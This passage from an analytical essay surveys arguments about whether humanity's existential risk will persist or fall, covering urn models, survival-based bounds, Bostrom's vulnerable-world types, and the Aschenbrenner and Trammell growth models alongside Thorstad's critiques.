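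Someone who has no idea what share of the balls is black can use Laplace's formula instead. If every share is equally likely at the start, then after n safe draws the chance of surviving m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When n is large, it hardly matters what counts as one draw. Humanity has about an even chance of surviving as many more draws as it has already made, and about a 1 percent chance of surviving a hundred times as many. The chance of survival therefore depends on how much invention is still to come compared with how much has already happened. This assumes that later balls are no more likely to be black than earlier ones, so anyone who thinks technology is becoming more dangerous should expect worse odds.

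### What past survival can show

Humanity's long survival limits how high natural extinction risk can be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated this limit by asking which annual extinction rates would make 200,000 years of survival implausible. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000 each year, a species would have a one in ten chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000 its chance would fall to about one in a million.

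Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how much bias arises because only survivors can examine the record. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction usually came within about 1,000 years, the few species that passed this step would mostly have done so early and would look back on a history of around 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on 200,000. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science always takes a nearly fixed and very long time to appear, which they find implausible.

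They say they cannot give a similar guarantee for dangers that earlier humans didn't face. For example, applying their one in ten standard to the 81 years since the first atomic bomb rules out only annual risks of extinction from nuclear weapons above about 1 in 35. A risk just below that would make extinction about 94 percent likely within a century, so the record rules out almost no estimate that anyone holds.

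A technology's short track record is not evidence that it is dangerous. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a standard formula for events that have never happened, which divides one by three times the number of periods observed. It gives an annual probability of about two in a million for natural extinction and four in a thousand for a nuclear catastrophe. The nuclear figure is higher only because the nuclear record is about 2,600 times shorter. The formula doesn't account for how many warheads there are or how likely anyone is to use them.

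The world's long survival is weak evidence that there is no simple way to destroy it, because new weapons usually come from a search guided by understanding, and natural processes involve no such search. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses a hypothetical stable form of water that could freeze the oceans on contact. If it were possible, it would presumably have formed by chance already. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction could have occurred in billions of years, whereas a designer who understood water well could look directly for the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen doesn't think this particular danger is likely.

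Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, but burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. A chemist who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole planet alight. Until the inhabitants learned enough chemistry, nothing in their history would have given them reason to worry.

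This example shows that such a world is possible, but gives no reason to think we live in one. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two, and nobody has shown where our world falls on it.

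### Inventions that protect against others

The simple urn calculation treats each draw as independent, but inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. A new virus is much less dangerous if good vaccines, protective equipment and early detection already exist. Bostrom allows for this by saying a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology appears and closes when people can afford adequate protection. He also suggests making the urn model more realistic by tying some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others, and by giving balls textures that hint at their colour.

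Some defenders of rapid progress go further and argue that every dangerous invention probably has at least one antidote, so humanity should draw from the urn as fast as it can. But each antidote also has to arrive in time. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with one antidote, and all twenty arrive in random order. If a danger is fatal whenever it arrives before its antidote, humanity survives only if every antidote arrives before its danger, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

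Humanity's odds are much better if it can survive for a while without the antidote. If a danger that arrives before its antidote has only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the meantime, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 percent. The length of the gap between danger and antidote, and how dangerous that gap is, therefore matter more than whether the urn contains an antidote.

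There is also no clear reason why every danger should have an antidote. Defenders of this idea point out that useful inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, but most useful inventions have nothing to do with any particular danger. Better bicycles, for example, wouldn't stop a virus. Defenders also argue that the necessary antidotes must exist because a fully developed technology would be safe, but this assumes what people who expect persistent risk deny. Bostrom, for example, thinks there may never be adequate protection against nuclear weapons, in which case the world would stay vulnerable for as long as people could make them.

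Protective inventions can be dangerous too. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to push large ones off course, but Thorstad notes that Ord and others think developing this would be a bad idea. The same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth, and its mining and military uses may be more likely to cause an impact than to prevent a natural one. So the draws clearly aren't independent, but the connections between them could raise or lower the total risk. How well protection can keep up with danger depends on the kind of danger and on who has to pay for safety.

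### Whether the dangerous inventions will run out

The premise that people will keep inventing new technology is plausible for the next few centuries but much less certain for the next billion years. People could choose to stop or be forced to, but permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. They could also run out of important things to invent.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Funding and chance affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but general progress makes neglected ones easier to develop, until even a small effort is enough. Bostrom writes that the conjecture could fail if some capabilities are physically possible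 but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or if some are within reach but nobody ever develops them.

If the number of basic capabilities is finite, this implies that humanity will eventually run out of new ones to acquire, which counts against the persistent-risk claim. Humanity would still acquire every important destructive capability that is possible, but after that it would need to survive only the dangers it already knew.

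The conjecture gives a reason to doubt that new dangers will appear forever, but it can't show that their combined risk will be small. Nobody knows how many capabilities are left, and even a finite list can be long enough to make survival unlikely, as in the example of 1,000 draws at 1 percent. If attack is still easier than defence when invention ends, the world would face a state risk for as long as civilisation lasts. People could also find new uses for old capabilities.

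Greater destructive power can also add only so much to the danger. Once a weapon can kill everyone on Earth, making it more powerful adds no further danger as long as everyone lives there. After that, risk rises only if such weapons become easier to obtain or use, or harder to defend against. Judging by nuclear weapons, a technology can become more powerful and cheaper without coming within everyone's reach. The project that produced the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Nielsen calculates that a later American bomb, the B83, cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive power, including its development. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because the materials were still hard to make.

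A series of one-off risks adds up in the same way as a continuing risk. This answers another objection, that many of the dangers of new technology are transition risks, like the feared ignition of the atmosphere by the first nuclear test in 1945. A hundred such transitions with a 1 percent risk each leave a 37 percent chance of survival, whether they take a decade or ten thousand years.

A single technology can also bring several transitions. In 1954, nine years after the first nuclear weapons, the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb that surprised its own designers. They expected the test, known as Castle Bravo, to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons, because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese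 fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one about the atmosphere.

### How good the evidence for a trend is

The trend is based on very few cases. Nuclear weapons are the only clear example of a human-made danger that went from impossible to fully developed. Most other large risks on the usual lists are predictions. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the most severe existential risks of this century come from technologies that people expect to develop, and Ord's highest estimates, for AI and engineered pandemics, were also mainly about future systems and pathogens. Extending the list into later centuries therefore means extrapolating largely from other forecasts.

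The list of risks may also have grown because the academic field is young and more people are looking. In 2009 Bostrom reasoned that because people had thought of many of the most serious risks only in recent decades, more probably remained to be discovered. That is a reasonable inference about discovery, but a longer list doesn't show that the world has become more dangerous. Some entries may turn out to be impossible or minor, and others may have existed before anyone thought of them.

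Published estimates have a similar problem. Bostrom notes that scholars who believe the threats are severe may be more likely to write books about them, which would make the danger seem greater than it is. As part of the case that risk has risen, Torres quotes Bostrom's figure of at least 25 percent as an estimate for this century, although Bostrom set no time limit.

Greater attention doesn't fully explain why the list of risks has grown, though. Hydrogen bombs would exist even if nobody had ever written about existential risk. The best defense of the argument appeals, as Thorstad does, to how risks arise rather than how many have been listed. If people gain more power to change the world, they will probably also gain more ways to ruin it. This seems a better reason to expect some new risks than the length of any list, but we can't infer from it how many there will be or how large.

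Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change, and cyanobacteria around three billion, without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces threats of its own making.

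The comparison is weaker than it seems because cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs are groups of species that stand out for having survived. More than 99 percent of all species are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence. Bostrom also mentions research on species whose own adaptations may lead to extinction. For example, a species that adapts to a very narrow habitat may lose the traits it would need to live anywhere else. As far as anyone knows, human-like intelligence has appeared only once, and we don't yet know how long humans will last.

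### Whether faster progress would bunch risks together

Klotz argues that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, so artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad, flexible abilities of a human mind) would have the same problem even if its goals matched human ones. If such machines also sped up invention, many new dangers could arrive within a few decades instead of over many centuries.

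Whether faster invention would increase the cumulative risk depends on where the danger comes from. If each invention carries a fixed risk when it arrives, inventing faster raises the risk per century but not the total, because humanity gets through the same list of inventions sooner.

If the danger instead lasts until protection arrives, faster progress can reduce the risk. Suppose a dangerous technology would appear in year 20 and protection against it in year 40, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The total risk over those 20 years is about 18 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the two appear in years 10 and 20, and the total risk falls to just under 10 percent. This is the best argument for speed, and some defenders of rapid progress rely on it.

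Faster technological progress reduces the total risk only if the protection is itself a technology that arrives sooner. A treaty, an inspection system or a habit of careful testing may take decades to build, however fast research moves. Suppose that ten dangerous inventions arrive 50 years apart, that society needs 30 years to bring each one under control, and that each carries a 0.1 percent annual risk until then. The total risk is about 26 percent, spread over nearly five centuries. If the inventions arrive five years apart and control still takes 30 years, the total risk is the same, but it all falls within 75 years, and society faces up to six uncontrolled dangers at once.

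The cumulative risk would rise if this crowding made each problem slower to solve. If the same governments and experts had to divide their attention and needed 60 years for each danger, it would be about 45 percent. It could rise further if one crisis made others worse, for instance if a war over one new weapon ended cooperation on controlling the rest.

A cluster of dangerous inventions doesn't clearly support the claim that risk will persist. If the number of such inventions is finite, faster progress would bring them all sooner, producing a short, very dangerous period followed by a quieter one. This is close to what the time of perils hypothesis predicts, provided that humanity survives the dangerous decades and can control the dangers that remain.

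## What makes a risk hard to reduce

A danger may be hard to control for four reasons. Defence may be technically harder than attack. A single careless or hostile person may be able to cause a catastrophe. Safety may benefit everyone while nobody has enough reason to pay for it. The protective technology may itself be dangerous. More money helps most where safety is underfunded, and may achieve little where one person can get past every precaution.

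### Attack and defence

Defence is hardest when a single successful attack is enough. A missile shield that stops each warhead with 95 percent probability has about a 0.6 percent chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. To have an even chance of stopping them all, it would need to stop each one with 99.3 percent probability. If warheads cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, the attacker can stay ahead however much both sides spend.

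Imperfect defences can work against a disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once vaccines, masks and isolation together prevent more than two thirds of infections. An engineered pathogen might spread faster or evade vaccines, but stopping an outbreak still wouldn't require protecting everyone.

A technology that makes defence easier, such as early detection of new diseases, removes this difficulty, as does something that makes attack harder. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium, for example, has made nuclear attacks harder.

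### One person is enough

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Suppose one person in a million belongs to this group. If a thousand people can use a weapon that could destroy civilisation, the chance that at least one of them would want to is about 0.1 percent. With a million people the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost 100 percent. Cheaper technology can therefore turn a negligible danger into an overwhelming one by giving more people access to such weapons, even if people become no more violent.

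One remedy is to limit how many people are able to carry out an attack. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur work, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. This works only while an attack requires scarce equipment or skill.

Secrecy is a poor way to reduce the risk from a dangerous discovery. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing. If Szilard doesn't explain why, few will listen, but explaining spreads the dangerous idea. Bostrom thinks that once the idea is out, even the optimistic outcome would involve police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot executions of people who keep the forbidden materials.

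In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes two milder remedies. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, to identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. Governments could also shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which Ćirković believes radicalises many of the people in that group. On this view, mass surveillance meant to catch such people might radicalise more of them.

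Both ideas have limits. A map of dangerous technologies would also help would-be destroyers, which is Szilard's problem again. The evidence on radicalisation relies heavily on a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. If ten people are able and willing to end civilisation, persuading five of them not to would barely reduce the risk.

Carelessness is easier to deal with than malice, because careless people don't try to defeat precautions such as the locks that prevent accidental use of nuclear weapons.

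### Who pays for safety

Existential safety is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if it counts only the benefits to its own people, it will fund a safety measure by itself only if the global benefit is at least 25 times the cost.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen additional spending over ten years would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That is a 5 percent reduction in risk for about 0.06 percent of world consumption.

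By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, 1/400 of the proposed rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures against smaller disasters. Still, if Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, part of today's risk is cheap to reduce and persists because nobody pays to reduce it. Their estimate gives little indication of what removing the rest would cost.

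Treaties that share the cost would help, and so would closer political union. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that union would help only to a limited extent. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population joined a single world state, the number of people its government protects would grow only twentyfold, whereas ending the time of perils requires risk to fall by a far larger factor. But risk need not fall in proportion to the number of people protected. A government with twenty times as much at stake might cut risk by much more than a factor of twenty if safety is cheap, or by much less if the remaining dangers have no technical solution.

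### Asteroid deflection

Asteroid deflection is the standard example of a protection that may be more dangerous than the threat. Thorstad cites evidence that the impact at the end of the Cretaceous killed every land mammal heavier than five kilograms. Stockpiling food would help some people survive a similar impact, but no amount of labour could deflect a large asteroid without new technology.

Because the natural risk from asteroids is so low, even a small chance of someone misusing deflection technology could outweigh the protection it offers. As a hypothetical example, suppose natural impacts carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction per century, and deflection would remove it entirely. Suppose also that each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war in which someone tries to use an asteroid as a weapon, and that one such attempt in twenty would end humanity. Misuse would then carry a 1 in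 20,000 risk of extinction per century, five times the risk that deflection removed.

Separating the safe part of the protection from the dangerous part would remove much of the difficulty. Telescopes can find threatening asteroids but can't move them. If astronomers found one several decades before impact, governments could then build a deflector for that object and control it jointly. This wouldn't work for a comet that arrived with little warning.

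Even purely defensive systems can escalate a conflict between nuclear powers, according to an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each side relies on being able to retaliate, so a shield that protects one country may look to the other like preparation for an attack. This mistrust makes the risk hard to reduce. Inspections might ease it, but the article warns that a smaller nuclear power may depend on secrecy to keep its weapons safe.

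### The controls Bostrom describes

Bostrom sorts the ways in which technology could devastate civilisation into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Policing that can stop almost anyone before they act |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons, for instance because whoever strikes first wins | Global governance that can settle disputes and enforce agreements |
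| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people profit from something that does slight damage each time and devastating damage in total | Global governance, with policing where individuals could break the rules |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident | More caution and risk assessment before anyone uses it |

All four are dangerous in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who want destruction. A general defence against the first type would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before the dangerous technology exists.

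Bostrom presents these vulnerabilities as one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against the reasons to fear such powers. The case for them is strongest if a cheap weapon that nobody can defend against is likely to appear. Licences and treaties may be enough where a danger depends on a few suppliers or governments.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

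Of the four obstacles, lack of funding seems the most likely to shrink without special effort, because people tend to spend more on safety as they get richer. Aschenbrenner (2019) built a model of existential risk on this tendency in *Existential Risk and Growth*, revised as a working paper in 2020. The model adapts the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a country develops, then falls once its people are rich enough to care about it.

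The model economy has two sectors. One makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, which include pollution control, laboratory protection and arms treaties. Each sector employs workers, who produce goods, and scientists, who improve its technology. The risk of existential catastrophe in year t is

δ_t = δ · C_t^ε · H_t^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ without a subscript is a constant. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by about β percent.

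In Aschenbrenner's main example, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety output both double, the risk rises by about 7 percent. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubles, society has to multiply its safety output by about 2.5.

Whether people choose to do that depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. When γ is above 1, it is worth less to the rich person, so as people get richer, giving up 1 percent of their consumption for safety becomes less of a sacrifice, while being alive doesn't lose value in this way.

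Suppose γ is 1.5, people consume $20,000 a year, and they value a year of life at $80,000. If their consumption rises fourfold to $80,000, the model implies they would value a year of life at $800,000. They would therefore move workers and scientists into the safety sector even if they are impatient and care little about the distant future.

The table shows the long-run results.

| | Fixed share of resources for safety | Share adjusts, γ above 1 | Share adjusts, γ of 1 or less |
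|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | Catastrophe certain | Risk can rise, then falls fast enough for survival | Catastrophe certain |
| ε far above β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The boundary between "moderately" and "far" depends on how productive research is. In the model, a larger population has more ideas, and the long-run growth rate of output per person is R times the growth rate of population. Survival is possible in the middle row only if (ε − β)/β is less than R. Otherwise economic growth raises the risk faster than safety research can lower it, even if nearly everyone works on safety.

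Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for R. If R is 0.5 and ε is 0.75, any β below 0.5 would make catastrophe inevitable, a possibility Aschenbrenner finds surprisingly realistic. Studies of asset prices and labour supply suggest that γ is above 1, but nobody has measured ε or β. Aschenbrenner infers that ε is larger than β because both existential risk and the share of output spent on safety seem to have risen over the past century. This inference relies on the same short, uncertain trend as the argument that technology keeps producing new risks.

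In a simulation of the favourable middle case, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year today, the risk rises for a long time before it falls, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 19.3 percent. Raising population growth from 1 to 2 percent for thirty years increases that chance to 20.8 percent, because people sooner become rich enough to want safety. But the prediction that faster growth improves survival would be very hard to test, because for hundreds of years anyone measuring the risk would conclude that faster growth had increased it.

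### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that consumption doesn't cause most of the risk. It does cause climate change, since people burn fuel to produce what they consume. But those who think existential risk is high worry mainly about AI and engineered pandemics, which become more dangerous as technology advances. In Aschenbrenner's model, the economy uses technology to produce both consumption and safety, so a proof about consumption doesn't necessarily hold for technology.

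Thorstad also doubts that moving people into the safety sector would always reduce risk. In the asteroid case, more labour can't provide full protection without new research, and the research could add more risk than it removes. In Aschenbrenner's equation, more safety output always lowers the risk, so the equation can't represent such a case.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that real societies don't allocate their resources optimally. Aschenbrenner's model allows for impatience, but not for short election cycles, errors of judgement or countries relying on each other to reduce the risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes a similar criticism from Shulman, that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. Aschenbrenner accepts that the allocation is unlikely to be optimal, but sees the optimum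 as a rough guide to what institutions will aim at over several centuries.

Competition need not entirely cancel the effect of wealth. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) models rival teams developing powerful AI. In the model, if racing raises consumption, the teams eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, but they may still invest less in safety than a single planner would. Outcomes are better when the teams trust each other or one has a large lead.

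The form of the model creates two further problems. First, the model uses the same ε and β for every danger, while *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* suggests separate values for fields such as AI and synthetic biology. Separate values could change the outcome, because risks from different sources add up. If safety spending eventually controls only nine of ten dangers, the tenth alone can make catastrophe certain. Second, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI's values will become fixed before anyone realises that consumption increases existential risk, in which case the shift to safety might never happen.

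### Tying risk to technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper replaces the original model. They first leave out policy and assume that each year's risk depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so the total risk at that level is roughly the annual risk multiplied by the number of years spent there.

Faster progress therefore reduces the cumulative risk if later levels of technology become safe quickly enough. If they don't, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Permanent stagnation leads to catastrophe in either case, because some risk remains every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to repeatedly returning the world to 1924. The risk was probably lower then than now, but the nuclear standoffs that followed would keep recurring, and eventually one would presumably end in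 catastrophe.

This argument gives no reason to expect that later levels of technology will be safe, so the model also includes policy. Let A be the most that people could consume with current technology, and x the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by funding pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The annual risk is a constant multiplied by A^α · x^β, where α and β are positive. Every technological advance therefore makes the world more dangerous unless people lower x enough to offset it.

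Survival requires β to be larger than α. Suppose technology doubles A while people keep consuming the same amount, so that x halves. The risk then changes by a factor of 2^(α − β). If α is 1 and β is 2, the risk falls by half. If β is no larger than α, the risk doesn't fall even when people give up all the gains from progress, and they can reduce it only by becoming ever poorer.

If β is larger than α and technology grows exponentially, the result again depends on γ. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for survival. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

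In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 25 years from now. It gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival from today. Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation started from the same risk today and the same γ but gave 19.3 percent, so neither number is much use as a forecast.

The 65 percent also depends on people giving up a large share of their potential consumption, which in the simulation exceeds 90 percent within 200 years of the peak. They would still consume over four times as much as at the peak, because technology would have advanced so far. Even with these sacrifices, the risk would take about 1,800 years after the peak to fall to one in 10,000 per century, and more than nine tenths of the remaining danger would come after the peak. The model supports the idea that risk can rise and then fall, but its time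 of perils is much longer than the few centuries that Ord expects.

The new model answers Thorstad's first objection, since technology drives the risk. It also partly answers the worry about dangerous safety research, because every advance can add to the danger and people can respond by banning a technology instead of inventing a countermeasure. But it still assumes that β is larger than α, which means that sacrifice can always outpace the danger. A cheap weapon that nobody could effectively ban would violate this assumption. The model also assumes an optimal policy, so the objection about real governments remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley's view that current policy is far from optimal.

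### Speeding up or slowing down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress lowers cumulative risk if policy is optimal and the risk comes from the level of technology. This is because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level, and the prospect of a richer future makes people more willing to protect it now. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology today raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

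Much of the benefit of faster progress comes from reaching strict regulation sooner, so this conclusion is not an argument against regulation. It also applies only if every technology that affects risk advances together. Suppose safety depends partly on something that technological progress doesn't speed up, such as trust between governments, and that the annual risk is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Long-term survival is then possible if A grows in proportion to the square root of time, but faster growth, in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, makes catastrophe certain.

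The exception matters because research policy rarely speeds up everything equally. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is close, even a few years of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones could be valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that targeted measures may reduce risk more than general acceleration does.

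The effect of speed is less clear for transition risks, which arise while people develop a technology rather than while they have it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number ζ to describe how strongly the annual risk responds to speed. Doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the annual risk by 2^ζ but halves the length of the dangerous period. Without any policy response, the total risk therefore stays the same when ζ is 1, falls when ζ is smaller and rises when it is larger. When ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by about 41 percent.

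In this model, an optimal policy makes acceleration safer if people are already giving up some consumption for safety. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, a brief acceleration then lowers the total risk for any ζ below 5. But this result assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration would probably not reduce transition risk in some other plausible models.

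A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the speed of progress with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This speed can be finite if faster experimentation raises transition risk more than proportionally, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

Suppose that at the current speed humanity faces a total state risk of 10 percent and a total transition risk of 2 percent, and that doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk. Doubling the speed then lowers the sum from 12 to 9 percent, but doubling it again raises the sum to 10.5 percent. If the state risk is instead 2 percent and the transition risk 10 percent, halving the current speed lowers the sum from 12 to 9 percent, and doubling the current speed raises it to 21 percent. Whether the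 world should speed up or slow down therefore depends on which kind of risk is larger, which the model doesn't determine.

The economist Charles Jones treats the danger as a pure transition risk in a 2016 paper and a 2024 paper on AI. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe these models, the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk, but people may want to stop at some level of technology. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Suppose also that they care only about their final consumption and their chance of surviving to enjoy it. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent.

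A high γ makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, while in Jones's it makes people want to stop development early. Stopping is safe in Jones's model because only new development carries risk. If existing technologies are dangerous too, a pause leaves that state risk in place and helps only if people use the time to reduce it or to make the next step safer.

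## Whether a civilisation could become safe for good

If existential risk eventually falls, a civilisation's chance of long-term survival depends heavily on how soon and how low the risk falls. Thorstad's models show how much these factors matter, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

### What safety is worth

The Simple Model in *High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and that the per-century risk, r, never changes. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then

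v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20 percent risk, the future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1 percent risk, it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The expected gain is f times the value of one century, whatever the initial risk, because a higher risk makes the cut more likely to save humanity but also shortens the future that would be saved. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth saves humanity in 2 cases out of 100, and each case saves an expected five centuries, including this one. The expected gain is therefore a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2 percent, the same cut saves humanity in only 2 cases out of 1,000, but each case saves an expected fifty centuries, so the gain is the same.

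Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent is worth half of one present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 present centuries, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk to 18 percent in every century is worth only five ninths of a present century.

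The result changes much more if the danger ends. In Thorstad's time of perils model, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r · (1 − r)^(N − 1) · v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second is the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

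If existential risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 82 percent, and the chance of surviving both centuries from 64 to 65.6 percent. The safe future that follows is worth 999 centuries, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 16 centuries. The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160, but its table gives 16, and the formula also gives 16. The answer would be 160 if the later risk were 0.01 percent per century.

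The table shows the value, in centuries, of the same 10 percent cut under other assumptions.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth hardly more than in the Simple Model at any of these levels of later risk, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. Even a later risk of one in a million per century would raise the cut's value only to a little under half a century. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, survival is practically impossible and they would do better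 to enjoy the time left.

The value of the cut also depends on how likely the drop is. Someone who gives the drop only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise expects a 20 percent risk forever, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries instead of 16.

Even the 0.1 percent risk in this example is far from lasting safety, since it leaves a civilisation practically no chance of surviving a million years. One of Thorstad's critics objects to assuming any constant risk after the dangerous period, because a constant risk makes eventual extinction practically certain. Thorstad replies that avoiding this near-certainty requires the risk to keep falling fast enough forever, and that such a fall needs an explanation.

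### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the danger came from humanity gaining power without wisdom, and that becoming wiser could end the danger. Bostrom describes an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks.

Ord's version treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues", such as prudence, patience and compassion. A group can have a virtue that its members lack. For example, a court with good rules of evidence may be fairer than any of its judges would be alone. Humanity could therefore become more patient even if individual people didn't.

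In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce risk so much. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations or held citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have led to more effort on climate change. But voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent requires a 200-fold reduction, and no reform of this kind has come close.

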